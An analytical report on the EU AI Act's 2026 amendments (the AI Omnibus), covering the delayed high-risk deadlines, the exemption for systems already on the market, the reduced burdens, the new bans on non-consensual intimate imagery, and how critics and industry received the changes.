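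August ended without a decision on the high-risk rules. *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 23 September that Virkkunen wanted to keep the original timetable, provided that the standards were ready and national authorities were in place. The standards bodies' presentation to the Council, dated the same day, gave projected delivery dates that made her condition almost impossible to meet. If companies needed a year with finished standards, as she had reportedly told Politico, the deadline for the standards had passed in August 2025. She may have wanted to keep pressure on the people drafting them, which an early announcement of a delay would have removed.

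Denmark, which had taken over the Council presidency, kept pushing for a regulatory pause. Its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, said in October that a pause was legitimate because companies lacked the standards and guidelines they needed to comply, according to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*.

Virkkunen effectively abandoned the original timetable on 11 November, when she announced "targeted amendments" to the Act at the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon. She said the standards did not exist yet, although "they need to be ready one year before the next phase". Kroet notes in *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty* that Virkkunen would not say whether the amendments would include a formal pause. At the same conference Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, accepted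 that the EU could join up its rules more efficiently but urged it not to give in to "the very heavy tech lobby". The Commission had repeatedly denied yielding to outside pressure over the timetable. The lateness of the standards partly supports that denial, because companies had not invented the problem, but it does not explain the parts of the November proposal that were unrelated to standards.

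### The proposal of 19 November

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the AI Omnibus, would have replaced the fixed starting dates for high-risk duties. Instead, the Commission would formally confirm that enough support for companies was available, and the duties would begin after a transition period. If the confirmation came too late or not at all, they would begin on a set final date.

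| High-risk systems | Original start | Start after the Commission's confirmation | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 6 months | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 12 months | 2 August 2028 |

If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that support was ready, for instance, the duties for CV-screening software would have started on 1 September 2027. Common specifications or the Commission's own guidelines could count as support, as well as harmonised standards, which gave the Commission considerable control over the date. A company would not know the date until the Commission acted, and could then be sure of only six months' notice, half of what Virkkunen had said it needed. This was a weakness in a measure that she had justified by legal certainty.

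The bill contained much besides the delay. Its other main changes were:

- The Commission and member states would encourage AI literacy among companies' staff, and companies would lose their own duty to ensure it.
- Providers that judged their system exempt from the high-risk category, because it did only a narrow or preparatory task, would no longer have to register it in the EU database. They would still have to document their reasoning.
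- Companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized would get simplified documentation and gentler treatment in fines.
- The AI Office would supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.
- More companies could process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.
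- Companies could test more high-risk systems in real-world conditions, and the AI Office could set up an EU-level sandbox.
- Providers of generative AI already on the market before 2 August 2026 would get six more months to mark its output as artificial.

The literacy duty had applied since February 2025 and did not depend on any missing standard, so the late standards did not justify removing it. In this case the Commission was cutting an existing obligation, as Virkkunen had promised in Paris. Removing the duty also accounts for the largest saving. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, puts the Commission's estimate at €222.75 million a year, compared with €68 million to €204 million for the delay.

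The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and that there were no alternatives it could meaningfully compare. But ministers had spent months debating alternatives, including a fixed two-year delay. Niestadt points out that the Commission's own guidance calls for an assessment whenever it has a choice between policy options. In the consultation, business groups asked for new dates, while campaign groups and citizens disputed the need for them. Small companies mostly asked for guidance, tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

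The AI Omnibus addressed the overlap between laws, Virkkunen's main complaint in Paris, less than the rest of the package did. A companion bill would let companies report cybersecurity incidents once, through a single entry point, instead of separately under several laws. The Commission left the wider question to the digital fitness check, whose consultation it launched the same day. The package also included a digital "business wallet" for signing and exchanging official documents across borders. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) forecasts that the wallet will save companies up to €150 billion a year. That forecast may be optimistic, but it is several hundred times the estimated saving from the AI Act amendments, and it supports Uuk and Tamkivi's view of where most of the red tape lies.

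## The 2026 law that delayed the AI Act, and how it was received

Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Omnibus in June 2026, seven months after the Commission proposed it. They accepted the longest delay the Commission had suggested but replaced its conditional starting dates with fixed ones. They also kept, in a lighter form, two duties the Commission had wanted to drop, and banned AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

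### From the deal to the Official Journal

Negotiators for Parliament and the Council had hoped to agree in late April. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they missed that target because they still disagreed about AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)* dates the political agreement to 7 May.

They had little time left. The 2024 timetable was still law, so if the bill had not passed before 2 August, companies would have had to comply with duties that both institutions had already agreed to postpone.

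Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, according to its press release, with 174 abstentions, more than a quarter of the members who took part. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council approved it on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed the law on 8 July. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. EU laws normally enter into force twenty days after publication, but that would have been too late, so the legislators shortened the wait to three days.

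### The new dates

European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved three of the AI Act's main dates and added a new one:

| Duty | Old start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
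| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for newer systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI tools for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the date for the other transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, also remained 2 August 2026. The Commission had wanted to give providers of existing generative systems six extra months to mark their output, but the legislators allowed four.

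The two new high-risk dates are the same as the final dates in the Commission's proposal. Under that proposal, the duties could have applied earlier if the Commission confirmed that support was ready. The legislators removed that possibility.

Parliament said in its press release that the postponement was meant to prevent legal uncertainty. In the law's preamble, Parliament and the Council argue that delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities would have made compliance in August 2026 too expensive. They also instruct the Commission to have its support for companies ready in time "to avoid further delays". They do not discuss the Commission's conditional trigger there, but a starting date that depended on a later Commission decision would have worked against both aims. A fixed date lets companies plan their tests and budgets now.

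Fixed dates also have drawbacks. Job applicants and borrowers will have to wait until December 2027 for the Act's protection even if the standards bodies finish early. If the standards are late, the duties will still take effect unless the Act is amended again. Companies may expect a second postponement after the first, so the fixed date gives them certainty only if they believe legislators will keep to it.

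### One company under the old and new calendars

Under the 2024 timetable, a small company that sells CV-screening software, for example, would have had to comply with the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. It now has until 2 December 2027, sixteen months longer.

For some products, the law does much more than delay the duties by sixteen months. Article 111 of the AI Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. By delaying the duties, the legislators also delayed the cut-off for this exemption. If the company launches a new screening tool in March 2027, the tool may never have to comply, whereas under the old calendar it would have had to comply before its first sale. According to the preamble, the exemption covers every later unit of the same type and model, so the company could still sell the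 tool to a new customer in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. If it launched the same tool in January 2028 instead, it would have to comply from the first day.

This gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027. How many will benefit depends on what counts as a significant change of design, because software companies update their products constantly. Replacing the model behind a product's scoring would probably end the exemption, but fixing bugs probably wouldn't. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a tool for government recruiters, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change significantly.

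Some rules already apply to the company. Since August 2026, any applicants who chat with its software have had a right to know that they are dealing with a machine. The AI Omnibus also confirms that the company may use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to find and correct bias while it prepares for the high-risk duties, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. It must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

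For a rejected applicant, the delay adds to the gap the Commission left when it withdrew the AI Liability Directive. Until December 2027, the AI Act does not require the company to keep the records she would need, and it may never do so if the tool is exempt.

### The burdens that the legislators cut

Smaller companies gained the most relief. Small and medium-sized firms, and slightly larger ones the EU calls small mid-caps, can document a high-risk system on a simplified form that outside assessors must accept. Most small and medium-sized firms can also set up a simpler quality management system, which the 2024 text allowed only for firms with fewer than ten employees.

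Small mid-caps also face lower maximum fines. For most breaches of the high-risk duties, the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small mid-caps the limit is now the lower of the two, as it already was for smaller firms. The maximum fine for a company with 400 employees and a turnover of €100 million therefore fell from €15 million to €3 million.

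The legislators went further than the Commission had proposed in reducing the overlap between laws, which had been Virkkunen's main complaint in Paris. Manufacturers of AI-controlled industrial machines would have had to follow both the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation. The AI Omnibus exempts machinery from most of the AI Act. In exchange, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must provide a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028.

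The AI Act still applies to medical devices, toys, lifts and other regulated products, but the Commission can switch off individual requirements if the product's own safety law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to decide which requirements to switch off, so EUbusiness is premature in writing that this power "effectively addresses any possible overlaps". Under the regulation, the Commission's decisions are delegated acts, not implementing acts as EUbusiness describes them, so Parliament or the Council can block each one within three months.

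The legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. Software that only makes a lift more efficient, for example, does not qualify unless its failure would endanger people. In line with Virkkunen's promise to remove duplication, organisations that must assess an AI system's effects on fundamental rights may now refer to their existing data protection assessment, which they might previously have had to repeat.

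Parliament and the Council cut less than the Commission wanted on two points. Companies must still support their staff's AI literacy, though they need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. The Commission had expected the largest saving in its proposal to come from abolishing this duty, so the adopted law will probably save companies less than the Commission estimated. The legislators also kept the registration duty for providers who judge that their system is exempt from the high-risk category, and only shortened the form. Without registration, the public could not have known which companies had exempted themselves.

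### The duties they added

The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The first ban covers "nudifier" apps, which remove the clothes from people in ordinary photographs. The regulation lists the bans separately, but the European Commission counts them together as the AI Act's ninth banned practice.

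The ban can also apply to providers of general image generators. A provider breaks it by designing a system to make such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the system to make it and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The preamble suggests filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse such requests and checking its output. A person who uses an AI system breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making such material. The ban does not cover cartoons and other unrealistic depictions of adults, or edits that do not increase nudity or change the sexual content.

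The AI Omnibus also makes it easier to fine companies that withhold information from their customers. If a firm turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must usually hand over the technical documentation and explain the system's known failures. The 2024 text already required the provider to cooperate, but the Omnibus spells out these duties and allows fines for breaching them.

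### How critics and industry judged it

Legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo believes the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that Brussels only gained time. She is right that the requirements have hardly changed. In December 2027 the maker of CV-screening software will face nearly the same rules on risk, data, oversight and accuracy that it would have faced in August 2026. But Parliament and the Council intended this. They write in the preamble that they wanted to ease compliance without lowering protection. Anyone who thinks the original requirements were reasonable will count that as a success. "Cosmetic" also seems too strong for machinery makers, who escape most of the Act, and for companies whose products the later cut-off exempts.

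Philip Haynes, an emeritus professor of public policy at the University of Brighton, is more neutral. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, he calls the law the first major revision of how the EU puts the AI Act into practice, and sees it as a product of the growing debate over how to balance innovation, competitiveness and public protection.

Industry mostly complains about the pace. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) summarises Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, many of which found the simplification campaign too slow, too costly and too complicated. Richard Longden of the chemicals company INEOS said the EU was "hardwired" to create rules and poor at removing them, and Martynas Barysas of the employers' federation BusinessEurope said that efforts to reduce burdens were "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks.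 Both were discussing a campaign of around a dozen bills, from agriculture to defence, so their remarks are only indirect evidence about the AI Omnibus, which passed quickly by EU standards.

Orgalim's *Simplification Report April 2026* (2026) is more closely related to the AI rules, because Orgalim represents Europe's technology industries, including machinery makers. It argues that the EU is still much better at adding regulatory costs than at removing them. Orgalim published the report before the negotiators took machinery out of most of the AI Act, so its members have since gained a significant concession. The AI Omnibus also supports part of Orgalim's argument, since it was meant to simplify the law but added new prohibitions, new grounds for fines and 2027 deadlines for more guidance. The prohibitions have a strong justification, but they still create legal work for companies.

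According to Stan, digital-rights groups think the campaign goes too far, a complaint Stan links to the weakening of the GDPR as well as the delay of the AI Act. The AI Omnibus lets more companies process sensitive data to look for bias, but it does not amend the GDPR, so some of this criticism applies to the separate bill on data and privacy. The criticism of the AI Omnibus is most convincing on the exemption for existing systems. A postponement until December 2027 can be defended as a response to missing standards, but a permanent exemption for a hiring tool launched in November 2027 is harder to defend, because the standards may have come out by then.

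### Forecast savings, but no measured ones

The Commission's published savings figures are all forecasts. *Simplification* (Bonini, 2026) reports an August answer to Parliament in which Valdis Dombrovskis, the economy commissioner, estimated that the digital omnibus would cut administrative burden by €860 million. He estimated that all the simplification proposals up to mid-2026 would save more than €18 billion a year, about half of the Commission's target of €37.5 billion by 2029. That total counts proposals, some of which Parliament and the Council could still change or reject, as they did with the literacy duty, although Bonini treats it as the value of measures already adopted.

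Orgalim cited a Commission savings estimate of €15 billion in April, and in November the Commission put the total at more than €22 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €22b red tape cuts as single market focus deepens* (2026). The increase shows that the Commission is proposing more cuts, not that companies are spending less. Orgalim's own estimate of €7.76 billion for its industries is also a projection of future savings. Savings on the high-risk duties cannot yet be measured, because no company has had to comply with them.

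### The position in late 2026

The AI Omnibus did not postpone the duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models. These duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaking them until 2 August 2026, when the rules became enforceable (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The developers of the most powerful models therefore came under stricter enforcement in the same week that makers of hiring software gained sixteen more months to comply.

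Missing standards cannot fully explain this difference. Parliament's research service notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models. It refers their providers to the Code of Practice, although following it does not create the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. Still, the Code had been available for a year when enforcement began, while makers of high-risk systems had nothing comparable. It may also have mattered that few companies build the most capable models.

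The AI Omnibus strengthened the AI Office. The Office is now also solely responsible for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as many chatbot providers do, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. There are some exceptions, such as AI for border control. The Office can demand access to a system, inspect a company's premises, copy its records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask for action from the Office, which must answer within four months. The preamble also calls for enough expert staff to use these powers.

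The first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and Parliament's research service found that month that the rest were still in development. Virkkunen had said in November 2025 that companies needed the standards a year before the duties began. Under the new deadline, that meant by 2 December 2026, about six weeks after the research service's finding. Unless the remaining standards were finished by then, companies will again have less time than she considered necessary.

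On 4 November 2026 the Commission published Virkkunen's second annual progress report, which covers the year to 31 July. The Commission's summary, *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification*, lists the two digital omnibus bills, the proposed business wallets and the AI Act service desk among the main achievements. It also lists action against online platforms under the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the two laws Virkkunen had been willing to simplify in 2024. The Commission plans a "thorough regulatory deep cleaning" of digital law, covering general and industry-specific rules, but the summary does not name the laws that would change.

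The second omnibus bill, on data, privacy and cybersecurity, is separate from the AI Omnibus and did not take effect with it. In its November summary, the Commission says that it has "put forward" the bill and does not report its adoption. This is weak evidence of the bill's progress, because the Commission calls the AI Omnibus a proposal in the same sentence, although it was already law by then. Until Parliament and the Council adopt the second bill, companies cannot use the single entry point that the Commission proposed in 2025 for reporting cybersecurity incidents.

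More changes are likely. The Commission's 2027 work programme, also published on 4 November, continues the simplification campaign and withdraws another 18 proposals (Bonini, 2026, *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027*). The Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, took the programme as a clear sign that simplification and competitiveness would remain high on the European agenda (*EU-kommissionen fortsätter förenklingsarbetet på det digitala området*).
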